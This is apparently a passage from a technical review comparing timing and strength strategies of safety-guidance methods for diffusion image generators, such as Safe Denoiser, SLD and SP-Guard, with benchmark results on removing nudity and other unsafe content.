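A ten-letter word with about two strokes per letter has a pattern of roughly 20 cycles per image width if it spans the whole picture, and roughly 160 if it spans a sign one-eighth as wide. In the earlier example with power 1024/f², an ideal clean estimate at index 780 of Stable Diffusion 1.4 recovers about 10 percent of the power at 20 cycles and 0.2 percent at 160. So when the Safe Denoiser stops, the large word is faintly present and the small one has hardly begun to form.

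A longer window might not solve this. If the small sign is one-sixteenth as high as the picture, it covers less than 1 percent of the area. The Safe Denoiser measures distance over the whole latent, so changing the sign's wording would barely affect that distance, even in the last step. To detect the word, a program would have to examine that part of the image separately.

Early steering could still prevent small unsafe content by changing the scene. For example, if the correction removes a sign, an offensive word can't appear on it. But this would only work if a reference set associated the word with a particular kind of scene, and offensive words can appear in almost any setting.

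UVR's results offer a little indirect evidence that early-only steering works less well on smaller content. With noise only in the early steps, it removed 78 percent of the nudity but only about half of the blood and 44 percent of the weapons, which often occupy less of the picture. Continuing the noise to the end removed much more of the blood but only slightly more of the weapons. The team used different detectors and thresholds for these categories, so size may not explain the differences.

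### Checking the finished image

An output filter complements early steering by using a classifier to check each finished image and block unsafe ones. It can catch unsafe content whether it came from the prompt, an uploaded picture or details added in the later steps, which early steering doesn't cover. It also preserves fine detail, since it either releases an image unchanged or withholds it.

Kim and colleagues present the Safe Denoiser as a safeguard to use alongside prompt and output filters. They argue that intervening during generation can make up for weaknesses in those filters, especially against adversarial prompts. They also suggest reusing a filter's training images as references for the steering, which would save work but could give both safeguards the same gaps.

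In the MMA-Diffusion results, 962 of 1,000 images were unsafe without protection, and 423 were unsafe with SAFREE and SGF. If a filter then missed 5 percent of unsafe images, about 48 would get through without steering and 21 with it. With steering, the filter would also block over 500 fewer images, so more users would receive a picture instead of a refusal. These estimates assume that the filter misses the same share in both cases. It might miss more after steering if the remaining unsafe images are less typical.

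A test of early-only steering combined with a filter would need human reviewers or a different classifier from the filter's. If the filter and the attack success rate both used NudeNet with the same threshold, the rate would automatically fall to zero, even if the filter missed many nude images.

To catch copied photographs, the filter could search the training set for close matches to each finished image. This would suit early-only steering, which leaves a few more near-duplicates than longer steering but gives better images overall. For editing, a second filter could check the uploaded picture before the model starts copying any unsafe content from it.

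Filters also have gaps. Xue and colleagues found very low rates of harmful images in some unusual categories and warn that their classifiers may have failed to recognise the harm. Small lettering probably needs a filter that can read text, because a nudity classifier would ignore it. Some decisions also depend on context outside the image. Yang and colleagues recommend context-aware moderation or human oversight for medical, educational, artistic and journalistic images, where nudity may be appropriate.

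## Methods that start later or adapt their timing

Unlike the Safe Denoiser, several safety methods leave the first sampling steps alone and guide the later ones, so that the image keeps the composition it would have had without guidance. Newer methods use the forming image to determine when, or how strongly, to intervene.

### Skipping the first steps

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (SLD) steers with text. At each step the network predicts the noise three times: without a prompt, with the user's prompt c, and with a description n of unsafe content, a list that includes violence, nudity and weapons. With ε for a noise prediction and λ for the usual guidance scale, the sampler uses

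ε(xₜ) + λ (ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ) − γ)

where the safety term is

γ = μ (ε(xₜ, n) − ε(xₜ)) + m ν

The strength μ differs for each value in the latent. It equals min(1, s |ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, n)|) where ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, n) is below a threshold, and zero elsewhere. (The published formula has "max" instead of "min", but the paper's text describes a cap that prevents artefacts.) The last part is a momentum term, where ν is a running average of earlier safety terms and m is its weight.

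A warm-up parameter δ then sets γ to zero for the first δ steps. The paper recommends a value between 5 and 20, and no more than half the run. According to the paper, a strong early correction could change the picture before its main parts have formed, whereas a long warm-up ensures that "only fine-grained details of the output are altered". The Safe Denoiser is designed to leave those details unchanged.

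The skipped steps still influence the result, because momentum builds up during the warm-up. If the raw push stays constant, the first push SLD applies is about 1.4 times the raw push in the medium setting and 1.7 times in the strong setting.

The table shows the four published settings, with the share of inappropriate images on the I2P prompts and FID on COCO captions.

| Setting | Steps skipped | Strength s | Threshold | Momentum m | Inappropriate | FID |
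|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9% | 18.76 |

The safest setting has no warm-up, but it also has the highest strength and by far the highest threshold, so the table does not show how much the warm-up reduces safety. FID rose as the settings grew stronger, but participants in a user study rated the protected image as equal or better in quality about 63 percent of the time at every setting.

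SLD starts later than the Safe Denoiser, but still early in the run. In a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.4, SLD's medium setting first acts at index 781, the last step that the Safe Denoiser corrects. Even the weak setting starts when the signal makes up only 9.5 percent of the variance. The two methods differ more in when they stop, since SLD continues to the last step.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detect-and-Guide*, also warn that early safety guidance causes "severe mode shift", meaning that the sampler produces a very different picture from the one it was heading for. Their method skips five steps and then guides only the parts of the image that look unsafe. To find those parts, they trained a text embedding on five unsafe and three safe images until the network's attention to it outlined nude bodies. If the outline covers at least 80 percent of the image, the program applies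 no guidance at that step, because such a broad outline usually means that no object has formed yet.

This selectivity seems to matter more than the delayed start. Li and colleagues measured FID between images generated from harmless captions with and without protection, where a lower value means less change. SLD's strong setting scored 41.14. Adding their detection map to that setting lowered the score to 28.04 and raised the share of nudity removed from 81 to 98 percent, even though their method normally starts two steps earlier than SLD's strong setting.

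### Negative prompts that act too soon

A negative prompt is less effective in the first steps because it has nothing to act on yet. Ban and colleagues studied this in Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 steps, using attention maps to see which part of the image each word influenced. The influence of "glasses" was focused on a woman's face within four steps when the word was part of the ordinary prompt, but not until the eighth step when it was the negative prompt. The network processes the two prompts separately at each step and the sampler combines only the results, so the negative prompt can't act on the face until the ordinary prompt has produced one.

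Across ten pairs of prompts, the influence of nouns in the negative prompt peaked at about step 5, and that of adjectives levelled off at about step 10. In one example, a negative prompt that started at the first step needed about ten steps to remove the object, while one that started at the sixth needed about four. After step 11, removal no longer worked.

Stopping the negative prompt too soon can create the unwanted object. In one case, the model drew no glasses without a negative prompt, but drew them when "glasses" was the negative prompt for only the first three steps. According to Ban and colleagues, subtracting an object from a plain background leaves an imprint of the object, and the network's own prediction shifts towards the object to compensate. Because successive noise predictions are very similar, this shift continues unopposed after the negative prompt is removed.

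They settled on a window from step 5 to step 15. In evaluations with the model GPT-4V, this window removed the object in 54 percent of cases, compared with 63 percent when the negative prompt was applied at every step. (The table's caption reverses these two figures, but the ratio reported beside them fits only this order.) The image from the shorter window was rated closer to the original in 83 percent of the GPT-4V comparisons.

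### Ordinary guidance works best in the middle

In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) similarly found that classifier-free guidance was harmful at the start of sampling, useful in the middle and largely unnecessary at the end. With the largest model they tested on ImageNet at 512 pixels, limiting guidance to 6 of 32 steps improved FID from 1.81 to 1.40. The shorter interval also allowed stronger guidance, with a weight of 2.0 instead of 1.2.

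A one-dimensional example shows the harm guidance does at the start of sampling. The desired data form two clusters, and the denoiser is exact, so network errors play no part. With guidance on throughout, samples drift far outside the data early on, and one cluster ends up with almost no samples. Turning guidance off at high noise brings both clusters back, while turning it off at low noise changes little. In real models, strong early guidance leads to a few similar "template images" for each prompt.

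The harm accumulates over several steps, so the team underestimated it when they switched guidance on or off in one step at a time. They also tried fading guidance towards the ends of the interval, which worked no better than switching it on and off. The best interval stayed at the same noise levels when they halved or doubled the number of steps.

With Stable Diffusion XL, their example images use guidance only where the noise is between 0.28 and 5.42 times as strong as the signal. The Safe Denoiser stops its correction at a ratio of 4.7 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Ordinary guidance in these examples therefore starts near the noise level where the Safe Denoiser's correction ends.

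### Why both rules can be right

Methods that start late and methods that stop early preserve different things. SLD and Detect-and-Guide are meant to remove the unsafe part of an image and leave the rest as it would have been, so a new pose or background counts as damage, while a change in skin texture may not. The Safe Denoiser's tests measure only whether images are safe, realistic and faithful to the prompt, so an image can score well on all three even if the figure is now in a different room.

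Kynkäänniemi and colleagues report that early guidance made whole groups of images disappear. That is a harm when the groups are different kinds of castle, but a safety method is meant to remove one group. The risk is that badly aimed guidance removes safe groups too, and FID would reflect this only if the loss were large.

Suitable timing also depends on the kind of safety signal. Text-based guidance suits a late start because, late in the run, the details in the network's own prediction for an unsafe description mostly fit the picture. The details in an average of stored images do not, so guidance based on stored images suits an early stop. The two kinds of guidance can also be used in sequence, as in the combination of the Safe Denoiser with SLD.

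### Where the conflict remains

Users cannot keep the original composition under early steering. This may not matter for an unsafe prompt, but Choi and Yoon found that SGF can also noticeably change harmless images.

Findings also differ on when nudity becomes hard to remove. In the SGF tests, moving a window of fixed length to later steps let more nudity through, whereas Ban and colleagues found that a later start made removal quicker. Li and colleagues' failures suggest that both can happen. Some nudity appears late, such as a nude figure in a painting on a gallery wall, which forms after the visitors in front of it. They found this easier to erase than nudity from a memorised image. When a prompt triggers a memorised image, the image is set in fewer than five steps, and guidance that starts afterwards has little effect. A warm-up therefore misses the best chance of preventing memorised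 nudity, and with an early cut-off, other safeguards are needed for nudity that appears late.

Ban and colleagues' accidental glasses raise a more specific problem for early-only steering. The Safe Denoiser also subtracts something from a blurry estimate and then stops abruptly. If the network pushes back towards the subtracted shape, a short window could occasionally produce nudity in an image that would have had none. Attack success rates fell, so this is not the main effect, but the attack benchmarks would hardly reveal it because most of their prompts produce nudity anyway. On harmless captions, Kim and colleagues reported FID and CLIP scores but not the number of nude images. Counting nude images on such captions with windows of three, six and eleven steps would show whether the problem exists.

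The Safe Denoiser's window covers 22 percent of the run, which would be between six and seven of the 30 steps Ban and colleagues used. That is longer than the three-step window that produced the glasses, but shorter than the ten or so steps their early negative prompt needed to remove an object.

### Acting when unsafe content becomes likely

No fixed window suits both the memorised nude and the figure in the painting, so some methods adjust the correction to the state of the image. SPELL's radius and the Safe Denoiser's similarity threshold are simple examples, since both turn off the correction for images far from the references.

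*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* weights its push by the odds of the unwanted content, p/(1 − p), and estimates the probability p by keeping a running score. At each step, the program compares the new noisy image with two predictions, one from the ordinary model and one from a model of the unwanted content. If the image lands closer to the unwanted prediction, p rises:

new p = old p × exp((‖x − a‖² − ‖x − b‖²) / (2σ²))

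Here x is the new noisy image, a is the ordinary prediction, b is the unwanted one, and σ is the size of the noise added at that step. The program also smooths the changes and keeps p between fixed limits.

The weight can rise quickly once the evidence consistently favors one conclusion, and nobody has to specify a starting or stopping step. If p starts at 10 percent and the exponent is 0.5 at each of four steps, p rises to 16, 27, 45 and then 74 percent, and the weight rises from 0.11 to 0.20, 0.37, 0.81 and then 2.8.

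In the CIFAR-10 tests, the method kept its FID advantage over negative prompts and SLD at high levels of safety for all four classes shown. The Stable Diffusion tests used only five prompts and included no check that the unwanted object was gone. For a picture of an English breakfast, the guidance weight rose when the negative prompt was about eggs and sausages, and dropped to zero when it was about a skyline. The step with the strongest guidance varied with the prompt and the run, and the image changed more when guidance peaked earlier.

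*SP-Guard* (Yu and Moon, 2025) adapts the strength of guidance but keeps its timing mostly fixed. It applies no guidance in the first 10 of 50 steps. During those steps, it measures how closely the direction in which the prompt pushes the image matches the direction of each unsafe concept. It averages each concept's similarity over the ten steps and uses the highest average as a risk score. It then applies guidance in proportion to this score, starting at four times the base strength and dropping to the base strength in later steps. A mask limits the guidance to the tenth of the latent's values that respond most to the unsafe concept.

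The observation period covers almost exactly the steps in which the Safe Denoiser acts. Yu and Moon see it as a weakness of SLD that it caps its strength at the same level for every prompt and pushes harder where the prompt and the unsafe concept differ than where they agree. They use the observation period to correct this. They also reduce the strength late to avoid artefacts, and the Safe Denoiser's cut-off has the same purpose.

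| Method | Unsafe, I2P | Unsafe, Ring-A-Bell | Unsafe, MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.2% | 78.5% | 67.3% | 19.36 |
| SLD, strong | 11.6% | 52.7% | 52.2% | 25.83 |
| SLD, max | 10.0% | 33.8% | 41.9% | 33.85 |
| SP-Guard | 11.2% | 25.5% | 48.6% | 20.78 |

The unsafe rates are averages over four classifiers, so they aren't directly comparable with rates from NudeNet alone. SP-Guard was safer than SLD's max setting on one of these three prompt sets and less safe on the other two, but it worsened FID far less. SP-Guard skips some steps, while the max setting skips none, but it also uses a mask and a risk score, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

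### Inspecting the clean estimate

Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*, choose when to intervene by checking the image as it forms. At each step, their program decodes the clean estimate into pixels and uses CLIP to measure its similarity to the word "nudity". It intervenes at the first step where the similarity exceeds 0.19. They call this method of choosing the step Adaptive Unrolling.

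The program intervenes by adjusting the numerical encoding of the prompt rather than the image itself. It continues until the clean estimate at that step falls below the threshold or it reaches a fixed number of attempts. It then restarts from the same initial noise with the adjusted prompt. If the new run also looks unsafe, the program repeats the procedure, up to three times in the medium setting and five in the high one.

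This avoids much of the trade-off between early and late correction, because the program can wait until the subject is recognisable and still apply its change from the first step of the new run. The final run has no added push, so its late steps refine the image as usual. An image that never exceeds the threshold is left unchanged.

| Method | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
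| No protection | 72.8% | 62.0% | 48.4% | 57.0% |
| SAFREE | 54.4% | 25.3% | 28.4% | 22.5% |
| Adaptive method, medium | 19.7% | 13.9% | 14.0% | 11.9% |
| Adaptive method, high | 5.4% | 10.1% | 6.9% | 4.9% |

These are the shares of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in which NudeNet detected exposed body parts. The SGF tests used a different detection rule, so the two papers' rates are not comparable. The FID values are also hard to interpret. The paper reports 12.92 for the high setting and 42.80 for SAFREE, but 2.78 for one retrained model, far below the 13.0 for the unprotected model.

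A different test gives clearer evidence that harmless images stay intact. When Sakurai and colleagues blocked one cartoon character in Stable Diffusion 3.5, images of other characters had an LPIPS distance of only 0.03 from the unprotected versions, compared with 0.41 for SAFREE.

They also compared the adaptive trigger with intervening at fixed steps and report that the adaptive one gave a better trade-off. This is the most direct test of adaptive timing among these methods, but the plots show nudity against computing time, not image quality. The medium and high settings need extra time only when something looks unsafe. Harmless captions took about 1.8 to 1.9 seconds whatever the limit on attempts, while unsafe prompts took up to 7 seconds at the highest limit.

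The search covers only the first 10 of 28 steps. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the signal makes up roughly 13 percent of the latent's variance by then, about three times as much as when the Safe Denoiser stops. The nude figure in the painting could still appear after the search ends.

### Computing when to release control

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) adds a controller to SAFREE or SLD. At every step the controller considers two possible corrections. One pushes directly away from the unsafe content. The other first removes any part of that push that would also weaken the harmless content of the prompt. A correction qualifies only if it passes three tests:

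- It is sufficiently compatible with the harmless part of the prompt.
- Its direction differs enough from that of the harmless content, by at least about 56 degrees.
- Its support map, which marks where the correction applies, has an average value of at least 0.08.

Among the corrections that qualify, the controller chooses the one that best matches the evidence of unsafe content. If none qualifies, it adds no correction at that step, and SAFREE or SLD acts alone. The third test could exclude small content. For example, if a map marks only a badge that covers 2 percent of the picture, the controller adds nothing.

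The image's state therefore determines whether the controller acts at a given step, but the correction always starts to fade 72 percent of the way through the run. It then decreases linearly to 15 percent of full strength. In a 50-step run, the correction has full strength for the first 36 steps, half strength at step 43 and 15 percent in the last two. The researchers chose the 72 percent mark and the other settings using a separate set of calibration prompts, and kept them the same for every benchmark.

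With SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attack success rate was 2.5 percent on Ring-A-Bell, 13.7 percent on UnlearnDiff and 16.7 percent on MMA-Diffusion. SGF's rates were 5.1, 16.4 and 42.3 percent. The first two differences are two or three images each, but the third is far too large to be due to chance, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 22 to 29 percentage points. Five doctoral students who did not know which method had produced each image found 13.1 percent of the MMA-Diffusion images unsafe with the controller and 47.9 percent with SGF, so the advantage is not an artifact of using NudeNet.

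The controller's image quality was no worse than SGF's, with an FID on COCO captions of 20.95 against 23.73 and a CLIP score of 30.36 for both. Yet the controller can act at full strength until the latent is about two-thirds signal, long after SGF and the Safe Denoiser have stopped, so late correction evidently does not have to harm FID. The controller builds its corrections from the network's own predictions for the original and filtered prompts, so the details in these corrections should fit the picture better than details from stored images.

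To see which parts of the controller mattered, the researchers reset one stage at a time to SAFREE's default behaviour and repeated the MMA-Diffusion test.

| Stage returned to the default | Attack success rate | Increase over the full method |
|---|---|---|
| None (full method) | 16.7% | – |
| Collecting evidence from the image | 39.4% | 22.7 points |
| Estimating the image's state | 41.9% | 25.2 points |
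| Choosing a correction | 45.2% | 28.5 points |
| Constructing the correction | 46.2% | 29.5 points |
| Setting strength and release | 49.2% | 32.5 points |
| All (SAFREE alone) | 60.1% | 43.4 points |

Removing the stage that includes timing had the largest effect, leaving only a quarter of the improvement over SAFREE. The other three quarters cannot be attributed to timing alone, because the same stage also sets the strength of the correction. The five increases add up to 138 points, more than three times the total improvement, so the stages depend heavily on one another and removing any one undoes much of the others' effect.

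The fade alone probably does not account for the extra safety, since it weakens the correction in the last 28 percent of the run. It could improve safety if late correction brings nudity back, as it seemed to in the SGF tests, but it more likely improves image quality. The ablation does not include FID measurements, and none of its variants changes only the release point. Removing the fade while keeping the strength unchanged, then measuring both nudity and FID, would show what the timing contributes.
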